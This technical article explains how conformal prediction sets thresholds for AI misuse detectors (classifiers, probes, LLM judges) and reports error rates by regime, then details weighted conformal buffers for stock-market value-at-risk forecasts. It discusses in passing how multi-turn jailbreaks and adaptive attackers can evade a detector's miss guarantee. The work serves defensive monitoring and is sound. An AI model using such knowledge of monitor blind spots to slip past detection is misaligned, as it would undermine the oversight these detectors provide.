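# Controlling the error rates of AI misuse detectors with one-sided conformal buffers, and reporting those rates by regime

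## How a threshold determines a detector's error rates

Companies that run AI systems use misuse detectors to decide which requests to block, which conversations to end and which accounts to send to a human reviewer. A detector here is any model that scores a prompt, response or action for harm. It may be a classifier trained on labelled examples, a probe (a small model that reads the internal activations of a larger one) or a language model prompted to act as a judge. For any of these, the operator must choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. The threshold determines how often the detector flags harmless users and how often it misses harmful use.

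Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, lets operators choose the threshold from labelled past cases. The threshold then keeps one kind of error at or below a rate chosen in advance, called the budget and written α, whatever model produced the scores. One-sided methods guard against error in one direction only, such as too many false alarms. The guarantee holds on average, so an operator can meet a 1% budget overall and still exceed it badly in one language, for one group of customers or during one week. Such conditions, which the operator can observe before the detector decides, are called regimes.

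Suppose a detector scores 100,000 requests in a day, and the operator later learns which were harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 1%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 990 of 99,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The delivered-harm rate is the share of all items that are both harmful and unflagged. It equals prevalence times the miss rate, which here is 1% times 20%, or 0.2%.

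These rates have different denominators, which causes much confusion about detectors. At a false alarm rate of 1%, more than half of the 1,790 alarms in the table are false, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. The team reviews about 500 legitimate emails a day at a false alarm rate of 1% and about 750 at 1.5%, a difference that would barely show in a test set with equal numbers of legitimate and phishing emails.

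Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both rates at once requires a better score.

### A threshold from ranks

An operator can aim for a 1% false-alarm rate by scoring a set of labelled harmless cases and setting the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. The conformal rule adds a small correction that turns this estimate into a guarantee. It requires a calibration set, meaning labelled cases that were not used to train the detector. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the version for false alarms, which uses only harmless cases.

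When a detector is calibrated on 999 harmless cases with a false-alarm budget of 10 in 1,000, the threshold is the 990th smallest of their scores, and the detector flags any new item that scores strictly higher. A new harmless item brings the number of harmless scores to 1,000. If nothing distinguishes it from the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 (lowest) to 1,000. To be flagged, it must score higher than at least 990 calibration cases, so its rank must be 991 or higher. Ten of the 1,000 ranks qualify, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, which matches the budget exactly. Ties can only reduce this chance, because a score equal to the threshold raises no alarm.

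For n harmless calibration cases and a false alarm budget of α, the rule sets the threshold at the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up and the "+1" counts the new item. With 999 cases and a 1% budget, this is the 990th smallest score. Using the 989th instead would let eleven of the 1,000 possible ranks trigger an alarm, for a false alarm rate of 1.1%. With fewer than 99 cases and a 1% budget, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list. The threshold is then infinite, so the detector meets the budget by never raising an alarm.

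The false alarm guarantee does not depend on the quality of the detector. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) derives it from the ranks alone, for any score and any distribution of data. Even a detector that returned random numbers would meet a 1% false alarm budget, but it would catch only about 1% of the harm. How much a detector catches at a given budget has to be tested. In an early demonstration by Angelopoulos and Bates, a toxic-comment classifier with a 10% false alarm budget flagged 70% of toxic comments.

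Bista and colleagues compared the conformal rank rule with ordinary tuning on three detectors of malicious email, using 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a 1% limit on false alarms. With the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as the detector, a threshold tuned on a separate validation set produced a false alarm rate of 4.0% on test emails. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8% but raised the miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%. Coarse scoring is a likelier cause of the tuned threshold's fourfold overshoot than bad luck in the validation sample, which held 1,705 legitimate emails. The model returned only eleven distinct values, so a large block of emails can share the score at the threshold, and the false alarm rate depends on whether that whole block is flagged. The rank rule always leaves the block unflagged. For GPT-4o, which returned ten distinct values, the rule reduced false alarms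 to 0.1% but raised the miss rate from 11.3% to 43.6%. The two methods gave almost the same results for a small classifier with 1,176 distinct values.

An operator who cares more about misses can apply the same procedure to harmful cases. With 199 harmful cases and a 5% budget for misses, the operator sets the threshold at the 10th smallest score and flags everything at or above it. A new harmful item is missed only if its score is among the ten lowest of the 200, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies this rule to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, where a jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules. It calibrates only on malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the attack succeeds, and ends a new conversation as soon as its running score crosses the threshold. The guarantee then limits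 the share of attacks that get unsafe content to the user. A guarantee over all conversations would be much less useful, because if one conversation in a hundred were an attack, 99% of conversations would be harmless even if the system stopped no attacks.

An operator can also satisfy this rule uselessly, by ending every conversation before the first reply. Together, the two rules show whether a detector is good enough for its job. Suppose the 990th smallest harmless score is 0.62 and the 10th smallest harmful score is 0.48. The false alarm budget requires a threshold of at least 0.62 and the miss budget requires one of at most 0.48, so no threshold satisfies both. The operator must relax a budget or find a better detector. If the two scores were swapped, any threshold from 0.48 to 0.62 would satisfy both budgets.

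### Errors that come in degrees

The rank rule counts errors as yes or no. Some errors have a size: a detector that lets through a mild insult has failed less badly than one that lets through instructions for a weapon. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has an upper limit and never increases as the detector becomes more cautious. Scale the loss to run from 0 to 1, and let λ be the setting that controls caution. For false alarms λ is the threshold itself; for misses, where caution means a lower threshold, it is the threshold with its sign reversed. Write R(λ) for the average loss over the n calibration cases. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

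n/(n+1) × R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α.

To prove this, suppose the operator could also see the new case's loss, and chose the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n+1 cases was within budget. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, its expected loss would be within budget too. In reality its loss is unknown, so the formula uses the worst possible value, 1, which gives the term 1/(n+1). This can only make λ more cautious, and more caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss stays within budget.

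The earlier threshold is a special case of the formula. Let the loss be 1 when a harmless item scores above λ and 0 otherwise. With n = 999 and α = 1%, multiplying the formula by 1,000 shows that the number of calibration scores above λ, plus one, must be at most ten. So at most nine scores can lie above the threshold, and the lowest such threshold is the 990th smallest score.

The formula also applies directly to the delivered-harm rate. Suppose an operator draws 9,999 items at random from ordinary traffic, labels them all, and counts a loss of 1 for each item that is both harmful and unflagged. A budget of 0.2% allows at most 19 such items, because (19 + 1)/10,000 = 0.2%. If the sample holds fewer than 20 harmful items, even a detector that flags nothing is within budget. A delivered-harm budget therefore constrains the detector only when the budget is well below the prevalence of harmful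 items, and the delivered-harm rate reveals little about the detector unless the operator also reports the prevalence.

The loss must never increase with caution. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that otherwise the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget. The share of alarms that are false, which review teams watch closely, can violate this requirement. Raising the threshold removes true alarms along with false ones, so the share can rise or fall, and controlling it requires other methods.

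### What the percentage averages over

The 1% in the guarantee is a probability over two random draws, the new item and the calibration set. But an operator draws one calibration set, computes one threshold and may use it for months. During that time the detector has a fixed false alarm rate, which may differ from 1%.

If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the false alarm rate produced by a random calibration set of 999 cases exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990, by a theorem in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Its mean is 1% and its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. Roughly 46% of calibration sets yield a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 1%, and about 7% yield one above 1.5%. The security team with 50,000 emails therefore has about a 7% chance of more than 250 extra reviews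 every day until someone recalibrates.

A stricter guarantee deals with this. The operator chooses a small probability δ and requires that, with probability at least 1−δ, the calibration set actually drawn gives a threshold whose false alarm rate is within budget. The procedure changes only in using a more cautious rank. With 999 harmless cases, a 1% budget and δ = 5%, the threshold moves from the 990th to the 995th smallest score. This lowers the average false alarm rate to 0.5%, but the detector misses more harm. With a larger calibration set, the average false alarm rate can be closer to the budget, so the extra caution causes fewer additional misses. Where labelled cases are scarce, the set may be too small for any rank to meet the requirement.

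*Conf-Guard* and *ConformalGuard* both provide the average kind of guarantee. In these papers, "at most 5% of attacks succeed" describes the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including calibration. That average is useful to a company that recalibrates weekly, but if a company sets a threshold once and then quotes the figure to a regulator, the high-probability guarantee is the honest one to report.

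### Exchangeability

The results so far assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, but the high-probability guarantee above requires independence.

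The exchangeability condition applies to whatever unit the operator calibrates on. Zhang and colleagues stress that whole conversations must be exchangeable but the turns within them need not be, and could hardly be, since an attacker adapts from one turn to the next. Their example is a developer who picks attackers at random from a pool and lets each try as hard as they can.

That example also shows that the condition is harder to meet for misses than for false alarms. The miss guarantee covers further attackers from the same pool, but real attackers come from elsewhere and, once a defence is in place, look for ways past it. Harmless users have no comparable reason to change their scores. A false alarm guarantee is therefore more reliable than a miss guarantee at the same percentage, even though the mathematics is identical.

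False alarm guarantees can still fail in less obvious ways, because traffic changes with the seasons and with new products. The labelled harmless cases may also be unrepresentative. In email security, Bista and colleagues point out, a message counts as confirmed legitimate because the filter cleared it, an analyst reviewed it or a customer vouched for it, and each route favours certain kinds of message. They also state that if the distribution of harmless items moves by a total variation distance of ε (the largest change in the probability of any event), the false alarm rate is at most α + ε. With a budget α of 1%, a shift of two percentage points could therefore triple the rate to 3%.

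### Regimes

Even with perfect exchangeability, the budget limits only the average error rate over all cases, a guarantee called marginal coverage. Suppose the budget is a 1% false alarm rate, and 90% of harmless traffic is in English, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, while 10% is in other languages, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, which meets the budget. But harmless traffic in other languages is eleven times as likely to trigger a false alarm, and it accounts for 55% of all false alarms. The overall rate also depends on the mix of traffic. If the share in other languages grows to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 2%, even though the detector and the rate for each group stay the same.

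An operator would usually prefer regime-conditional coverage, an error rate that stays within budget inside each named regime. Statisticians have shown that it is impossible to go further and guarantee that each individual harmless prompt, however unusual, has at most a 1% chance of setting off an alarm. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) restates a result from earlier work by Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. If a method predicts a numerical outcome and guarantees coverage at every input for every possible distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input that does not recur in the data.

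The same reasoning applies to detectors. For any prompt x that is not in the calibration set, we can imagine a world identical to the real one except that, very rarely, x occurs as a harmless request. The guarantee must hold in that world too, so the detector can flag x there at most 1% of the time. If x is rare enough, the calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the detector must treat x the same way in both. It can therefore flag x at most 1% of the time in the real world, even if x is a request for a nerve agent. Because this holds for every such x, a detector with this guarantee would do no better than one that raised alarms at random.

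Barber and colleagues also prove a new result about a weaker requirement than coverage for every input, namely coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least some minimum share of the population, say 10%, without naming the subgroups in advance. No method can do this essentially better than a crude one, which multiplies the overall allowed error rate by that minimum share. To keep false alarms at 1% in every possible tenth of traffic, the operator would run the whole detector at 0.1%, since in the worst case all the errors fall in a single tenth. Most detectors would miss a lot of misuse at that setting.

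Neither result applies to a short list of groups fixed in advance. The impossibility comes from inputs that calibration never sees, whereas a named group such as "requests in Portuguese" contributes many calibration cases. Exchangeable cases remain exchangeable when the operator keeps only those in one group, so the rank argument still works within each group, and each can have its own threshold. The false alarm rule already conditions on a group defined by its true label, because it calibrates on harmless cases alone. Using separate thresholds requires the operator to fix the groups without looking at the calibration scores, to know which group a new item belongs to before deciding on it, and to have enough labelled cases in each group. With a 1% false alarm budget, a group needs at least 99 harmless cases, or the detector never flags anything in that group.

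Much current research tries to control error rates at a level finer than a few coarse groups but short of the single input, where such control is unattainable. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, warn that marginal validity can hide severe local failures, and they sort the remedies into two families. One changes the score so that the same value means the same thing everywhere. The other keeps the score and changes the threshold, for instance by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. Weighting needs no hard borders between groups, but it loses the exact guarantee within each group. The error rate under given conditions comes close to the budget only when there are enough similar past cases.

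## The original case: a safety buffer for stock-market loss forecasts

A bank with a portfolio of shares needs to know how much it could lose on a bad day. The standard estimate is value-at-risk, the loss that the portfolio will exceed with a small, stated probability. If the one-day value-at-risk of a $100 million portfolio is $3 million at the 99% level, the bank should lose more than $3 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Each such day is called an exceedance, and the budget α is 1%.

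Loss forecasts can cost a bank money by being too low or too high. Under the Basel rules for bank capital, a bank whose losses exceed its forecasts too often in a year must hold more capital against its trading. A bank that forecasts too high also ties up capital and trades less than it safely could. The best forecast is therefore the lowest one that losses don't exceed more often than allowed.

Exceedances tend to cluster because markets alternate between calm and volatile periods, and many forecasting models adjust slowly. A bank can meet a 1% budget over ten years even if most of its exceedances fall within a few weeks of crisis, when losses are largest. This is the same problem of regimes, except that the regimes are defined by market stress instead of language. *Taming Tail Risk* (Schmitt, 2026) addresses it by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new one.

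### Computing the buffer

The method can start from any forecasting model. Before trading opens on day t, the model issues a forecast q̂ₜ of the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. At the close, the bank learns the actual loss yₜ and records the score

sₜ = yₜ − q̂ₜ.

A positive score is the amount by which the loss exceeded the forecast. Most scores are well below zero, because the loss on an ordinary day is far below its 99th percentile. The bank wants a buffer that today's score will exceed only 1% of the time, and it adds this buffer to today's forecast to get the bound. If the model's forecasts have been too high, the buffer is negative and the bound is lower than the forecast.

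If all past days counted equally, the rank rule from the previous section would supply the buffer. Schmitt instead gives each past day i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−λ(t − i)) × exp(−‖zᵢ − zₜ‖² / 2h²).

The first factor gives more weight to recent days. With a decay rate λ of 0.01, a day loses about 1% of its weight each day and half of it in 69 days. The second factor gives more weight to days when market conditions were similar to today's. Conditions are measured by z, which consists of the volatility of returns over the previous 21 trading days and the average size of the daily return, up or down, over the previous five. Both measurements use data only up to the day before, so the bank knows them when it issues the forecast. The bandwidth h determines how quickly weight falls as conditions differ. A day whose conditions are at distance h from today's keeps 61% of its weight, and a day at distance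 2h keeps 14%. Schmitt calls the version with both factors regime-weighted calibration. Without the similarity factor, it becomes time-weighted calibration.

To find the buffer, the bank sorts the past scores from smallest to largest and adds up their weights until they reach a certain share of the total weight W. That share is the corrected level

ρ = min{1, (1 − α)(1 + 1/W)}.

Like the "+1" in the rank rule, the term 1/W accounts for today's score, which counts as a case of weight 1. When all weights equal 1, W is the number of past days and the formula gives the same rank as before.

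Similarity weighting can leave the bank relying on very few days. Schmitt monitors this with the effective sample size, W² divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 100 for a hundred equally weighted days and close to 1 when one day holds nearly all the weight. On days when the effective sample size falls below a chosen floor, the method weights by recency alone. An earlier version of the paper set the floor at 30 or 100, depending on the forecasting model.

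### An example with eight days

Suppose a slow model forecasts a loss of $2.0 million every day. The bank has eight past days to learn from, two of them volatile. Eight days are too few for a 1% budget, so this example uses 25%. The decay rate is 0.05, the bandwidth is 1, and the distance between volatile and calm days is 2. Losses and scores are in millions of dollars, and a negative loss is a gain.

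| Days ago | Market | Loss | Score | Weight if today is calm | Weight if today is volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.951 | 0.129 |
| 2 | Calm | −0.6 | −2.6 | 0.905 | 0.122 |
| 3 | Calm | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.861 | 0.116 |
| 4 | Volatile | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.111 | 0.819 |
| 5 | Volatile | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.779 |
| 6 | Calm | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.741 | 0.100 |
| 7 | Calm | −0.2 | −2.2 | 0.705 | 0.095 |
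| 8 | Calm | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.670 | 0.091 |
| Total | | | | 5.049 | 2.251 |

If today is calm, the corrected level is 0.75 × (1 + 1/5.049), or 89.9%. The five smallest scores have 81.0% of the total weight, and adding the sixth raises the share to 95.7%, which exceeds the corrected level. The buffer is therefore the sixth score, 0.2, and the bound is $2.2 million. With equal weights, the rule would use the seventh score, 0.8, and the bound would be $2.8 million. The weighted bound is lower because the two largest errors happened on volatile days, which get little weight when the market is calm.

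If today is volatile, only two past days resemble it and the total weight is 2.251. The formula gives 0.75 × (1 + 1/2.251), or 108.3%. The weights, as shares of their total, cannot add up to more than 100%, so the formula's cap applies and the buffer is the largest past score, 1.5. The resulting bound of $3.5 million lacks the method's intended guarantee, even though it looks sensible.

### The coverage gap

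The earlier version of the paper derived an exact guarantee by assuming weighted exchangeability, which means that past and present scores are interchangeable once each is weighted by the true ratio of the case's probability now to its probability then. This assumption is reasonable when an analyst knows how the calibration population differs from the new one. Schmitt's weights, however, come from a formula with tuned settings, so treating them as the true ratios assumes that the market changes exactly as the formula implies. In the revised version, Schmitt calls this circular and keeps the old result only as a benchmark to motivate the corrected level.

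The revision also replaces the term "risk control", which the earlier version used for the method, with "calibration". In this literature, "risk control" refers to the broader technique for errors that come in degrees, but Schmitt's method controls only whether a loss exceeds its bound.

The new theorem allows any weights, at the price of a gap. Given the path of market conditions up to today, the probability of an exceedance is at most α + ε, where

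ε = 2 × Σ [wᵢ / (W + 1)] × d(Pᵢ, Pₜ).

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of the score on past day i, Pₜ is the distribution of today's score, and d is the total variation distance between the two. If the days with the most weight had the same error distribution as today, the gap is zero.

In the proof, the weights are fixed numbers once the path of market conditions is known. A 2023 theorem by Barber, Candès and two co-authors then bounds the loss of coverage in terms of how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when one past score is swapped with today's. If the scores are independent, a swap changes the distribution at only two positions, the past day's and today's. Each position contributes at most d(Pᵢ, Pₜ), which gives the factor of 2.

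To make the gap easier to interpret, Schmitt assumes that error distributions change smoothly. The distance between two days' distributions is at most L_z times the difference in market conditions plus L_t times the number of days between them. The gap then splits into two terms:

ε ≤ 2L_z × (weighted average difference in conditions) + 2L_t × (weighted average age).

A narrower bandwidth reduces the first term, regime mismatch, and faster decay reduces the second, drift. Either change also lowers the effective sample size and makes the buffer noisier, which limits how far the bank can reduce both terms. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable because no method can guarantee coverage under every possible condition.

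At a 1% budget, the gap can easily exceed the budget. With the tuned settings in Schmitt's experiments, the average age of past days is between 73 and 287 days. Even at 73 days, the drift term stays below one percentage point only if the error distribution moves by less than about 0.007 percentage points a day. Nobody can measure L_t that precisely from market data. The theorem helps explain what each setting does, but a bank could not use it to certify an exceedance rate.

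The theorem also assumes that, given the path of market conditions, the scores are independent and each depends only on the conditions of its own day. This cannot be exactly true in the experiments, because Schmitt computes the conditions from the same returns that produce the losses. The daily change in the five-day average shows how the newest return compares in size with the one it replaced. Someone who knows the whole path therefore knows much about the size of the past losses, which the proof treats as still random. Schmitt describes both assumptions as approximations for financial data.

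### When the total weight is too small

The volatile day in the example shows that the theorem is missing a condition. The ordinary rank rule needs at least 99 calibration cases for a 1% budget, and the weighted rule needs the same minimum for the total weight W. In general, the level (1 − α)(1 + 1/W) exceeds 1 when W is less than (1 − α)/α, which is 3 for a 25% budget and 99 for a 1% budget. The 2023 theorem then requires an infinite buffer. Schmitt's formula caps the level at 1 and uses the largest past score, so the proof does not cover the bound that the bank issues.

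The guarantee itself can fail, even when the coverage gap is zero. The gap is zero, for example, with 50 equally weighted past days and independent scores from a single distribution. Today's score is then the largest of the 51 with probability 1/51, so the exceedance rate is about 2%, above the 1% maximum stated in the theorem.

Quite ordinary settings fall below the limit. With a decay rate of 0.01 and a window of 252 days, about one year of trading, the recency weights add up to

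e^(−0.01) + e^(−0.02) + … + e^(−2.52) ≈ 91.5.

This is less than 99, and the level before capping is 100.08%. The check on effective sample size does not catch the problem. The squared weights add up to 49.2, so the effective sample size is 91.5² / 49.2, or about 170, well above both floors. It can never be smaller than W, because no weight is greater than 1 and the squared weights therefore cannot add up to more than W. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread, so halving every weight would leave it unchanged, but the correction depends on the total weight.

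Nor would the fallback help here. It restores the recency weights, which still add up to only 91.5.

When the buffer is the largest past score, the same proof supports a budget of 1/(W + 1), where W is the total weight. With these settings that is 1.08% instead of 1%, a slight difference. The difference can be serious in a rare regime. Forty past days with a weight of 0.5 each have an effective sample size of 40, enough to pass a floor of 30, but their total weight is 20, so the proof supports a budget no lower than 4.8%. A bank can avoid the problem by checking W as well as the effective sample size, and by lengthening the window or slowing the decay when W is too low.

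At a decay rate of 0.01, the total weight cannot exceed 99.5 however long the window is, so the buffer is always the worst recent error or very close to it. Schmitt's sensitivity test is consistent with this. For the slowest forecasting model, raising the decay rate to 0.01 cut exceedances to 0.29% but increased the average bound to $7.44 million per $100 million of portfolio, compared with $5.21 million at the tuned setting. Schmitt attributes the increase to the smaller effective sample, which makes the correction enlarge the buffer. More specifically, the arithmetic suggests that the correction has reached its cap or nearly reached it.

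The earlier version of the paper left the correction out of its experiments and called the difference negligible when the weights are large. But its slowest model used a decay rate of 0.01 and a 756-day window, so the weights added up to 99.4. The correction would have raised the level from 99% to 99.995%, which for most purposes means using the largest score in the window. The revision applies the correction in every experiment.

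### Seven years of market data

Schmitt tested the method on a broad index of US shares from the Center for Research in Security Prices, using data from 1990 to 2024. The data up to January 2011 were used to train the forecasting models, and the next seven years to choose the settings. The test covered the remaining 1,751 trading days, from January 2018 to December 2024, which include the COVID-19 crash of 2020.

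The base forecasts came from three models. Historical simulation takes its forecast from the losses of the previous 500 days, so it reacts slowly. GARCH, a standard statistical model, reacts quickly because it calculates today's volatility from recent volatility and returns. The third is a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees and uses recent returns, volatility and price ranges.

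Without a buffer, all three forecasting methods exceeded the 1% budget. Losses exceeded the forecast on 1.83% of days with historical simulation (32 days), 1.94% with GARCH (34 days) and 4.05% with the tree model (71 days). A 1% rate would have given 17 or 18 days. Time-weighted calibration reduced the rates to between 0.86% and 0.91%, and regime-weighted calibration reduced them to between 0.63% and 0.80%. The regime-weighted rates suggest that those buffers were larger than necessary. For GARCH with regime weighting, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate was 0.17% to 0.80%, entirely below the budget.

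The method is meant to hold the rate steady across regimes, so Schmitt also sorted the test days into five equal groups by recent volatility. The table shows the exceedance rate in each group for both weighted methods and for conformal PID control, one of several feedback methods that adjust the bound after each day's result. The last column is the average distance from the 1% budget, in percentage points.

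| Forecasting model | Calibration | Calmest fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Most volatile fifth | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | PID | 2.28% | 0.57% | 0.86% | 2.00% | 1.71% | 0.71 |
| | Time-weighted | 0.85% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 1.43% | 1.14% | 0.37 |
| | Regime-weighted | 1.42% | 0.57% | 0.00% | 0.29% | 0.86% | 0.54 |
| GARCH | PID | 2.56% | 1.14% | 0.29% | 0.86% | 0.57% | 0.60 |
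| | Time-weighted | 2.28% | 0.86% | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.57% | 0.66 |
| | Regime-weighted | 1.42% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.57% | 0.54 |
| Tree model | PID | 2.85% | 0.86% | 0.57% | 0.86% | 1.14% | 0.54 |
| | Time-weighted | 1.42% | 0.86% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 1.14% | 0.31 |
| | Regime-weighted | 1.14% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 1.14% | 0.31 |

Schmitt's main evidence for the weighted methods comes from historical simulation in the most volatile fifth of the test period. There, adaptive conformal inference, another feedback method, had an exceedance rate of 2.29%, compared with 1.14% for time weighting and 0.86% for regime weighting. But that fifth contains only about 350 days, so these rates represent eight, four and three exceedances. Because the methods ran on the same days, the comparison is somewhat more precise than the counts suggest. Even so, in the case most favourable to time weighting,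 where its four exceedances all fell on days when adaptive conformal inference also failed, time weighting would have done better on only four days. If the two methods were equally good, all four differences would favour the same method one time in eight.

Schmitt explains the difference by timing. Feedback methods widen the bound only after a run of exceedances, whereas weighted methods move it as soon as market conditions change. This can explain at most a small part of the gain, since time weighting achieved most of it and does not use market conditions. The weighted methods' more conservative bounds in general explain more. Over the whole test period, the feedback method had 26 exceedances, time weighting 15 and regime weighting 11. The exceedances were almost as concentrated in volatile periods under the weighted methods, with 27% of each method's total falling in the most volatile fifth,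 compared with 31% under feedback.

The calmest fifth of days is also over budget in eight of the table's nine rows, and with GARCH it has the highest exceedance rate under every method. Regime weighting reduced the GARCH rate from 2.28% to 1.42%, or from eight events to five. A bank may worry less about these exceedances because losses on calm days tend to be smaller, but they count just as much as those in a crisis when measuring regime-conditional coverage.

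### Sixteen portfolios and the cost of caution

Schmitt repeated the test on sixteen portfolios of US shares, ten grouped by industry and six by company size and valuation, without changing the settings tuned on the index. The next table gives the average exceedance rates in the most volatile fifth of days, again for a 1% budget, and the average bound in millions of dollars per $100 million of portfolio.

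| Calibration | Historical simulation: rate | Bound | GARCH: rate | Bound | Tree model: rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55% | 3.89 | 0.89% | 3.23 | 4.93% | 2.44 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1.64% | 5.21 | 0.54% | 3.99 | 1.12% | 4.50 |
| Time-weighted | 1.21% | 5.54 | 0.59% | 3.88 | 1.04% | 4.47 |
| Regime-weighted | 0.82% | 6.27 | 0.45% | 4.63 | 1.30% | 3.92 |

With historical simulation, the methods rank in the same order as on the index, now based on about 5,600 portfolio-days of stress. The sixteen portfolios are not independent tests, because US shares tend to fall together, but the result is less likely to be due to chance on a few days. Regime weighting brought the stressed rate below 1%, while time weighting left it slightly above. Regime weighting also widened the average bound by 13%, and the two methods were almost equally accurate, missing the budget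 by 0.18 and 0.21 percentage points.

Regime weighting helped little with GARCH, which already follows volatility and had a stressed exceedance rate within budget before any calibration. It lowered that rate further, from 0.59% under time weighting to 0.45%, but made the average bound 19% wider. Schmitt concludes that similarity weighting is unnecessary for such a model. If the forecast already accounts for market conditions, its errors are much the same in every regime, so ignoring dissimilar days only discards data.

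The tree model showed a third pattern, with regime weighting producing a bound 12% narrower than time weighting across the portfolios but a higher stressed exceedance rate, 1.30% against 1.04%. On the index, the bound was 17% narrower, averaging $3.13 million against $3.75 million. Most of that difference came from the settings, because Schmitt tuned the two methods separately and the regime-weighted one ended up with a 756-day window. With the same window and decay rate, time weighting had an average bound of $3.23 million, so similarity weighting accounts for only $0.10 million of the $0.62 million difference.

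A looser budget of 2.5% should give a clearer comparison, since there are more exceedances to count. At this budget, adaptive conformal inference kept the stressed rate across the sixteen portfolios within budget for all three models, at 2.05%, 1.48% and 1.86%. Time weighting also stayed within budget for all three. Regime weighting did so for historical simulation and GARCH but reached 2.86% with the tree model. Two other feedback methods, PID control and a self-tuning version of adaptive conformal inference, went over budget with historical simulation, at 2.55% and 3.12%. Some feedback methods were therefore still weak under stress when the forecasting model was slow.

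No form of calibration compensated for a poor forecasting model. With historical simulation, exceedances still clustered in time under every calibration method Schmitt applied, and at most one of the sixteen portfolios passed a standard test for such clustering. A buffer moves the forecast up or down, but it cannot make a slow model respond to a change sooner. Schmitt recommends using time weighting by default and adding regime weighting when the forecasting model adapts slowly.

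### Unreliable regime signals and the size of losses

Regime weighting depends on measurements of market conditions, which can lag behind events. On the first day of a crash, volatility over the previous 21 days is still low, so the method gives most weight to calm days when they are least relevant. Zhong (2026), in *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk*, examines the same weakness in a different correction, where the buffer is proportional to v^ρ and v is measured volatility. (This ρ is unrelated to Schmitt's corrected level.) At ρ = 0 the buffer does not depend on measured volatility, and at ρ = 1 it doubles when measured volatility doubles.

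Zhong tested the idea on six exchange-traded funds, with a 5% budget and 1,730 test days for each. On stressed days, historical simulation alone had an exceedance rate of 17.2%. A buffer that ignored volatility reduced this to 7.8%, and a fully proportional one to 6.2%. Zhong then simulated a sluggish signal by cutting measured volatility to 40% of its value on stressed days. The buffer that ignored volatility was unaffected, but the proportional buffer's exceedance rate rose to 8.7%. A rule that chose ρ from recent data, giving priority to stressed days, did no better, at 8.9%. Because Zhong imposed the distortion, the experiment shows how much a bad signal would raise the exceedance rate, but not how often real signals are that bad.

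Value-at-risk also ignores how far a loss goes beyond the bound, so the 2019 revision of the Basel rules bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting* (Ye, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to account for the size of exceedances in calibration. Its loss function adds a fixed penalty for each exceedance and a further penalty for its depth, up to a limit. Its equal-weight guarantee requires a calibration size of n ≥ B/α − 1, where B is the largest possible value of the loss function. For a yes-or-no error (B = 1) and a 1% limit on the error rate (α = 0.01), the minimum is 99 cases. Schmitt's theorem omits the weighted form of this condition.

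Their regimes come from the wider economy. Each month an algorithm summarises 107 US economic series, using only figures available by the end of the previous month, and labels the new month calm, normal or turbulent. Past days with the same label as today get three times the weight they would otherwise have. In tests on eight exchange rates, the method had an exceedance rate of 2.51% against a target of 2.5%. Its joint score for the two forecasts, where lower is better, was 0.431, against 0.439 for the best competing method, which also uses weights. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). The improvement was 4.4% in turbulent months and 0.5% in calm ones. The full method improved the score by 0.032 over the uncalibrated forecasts. Ye and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that, 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.013), to regime weighting.

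## Applying the buffer to a harmful-output detector

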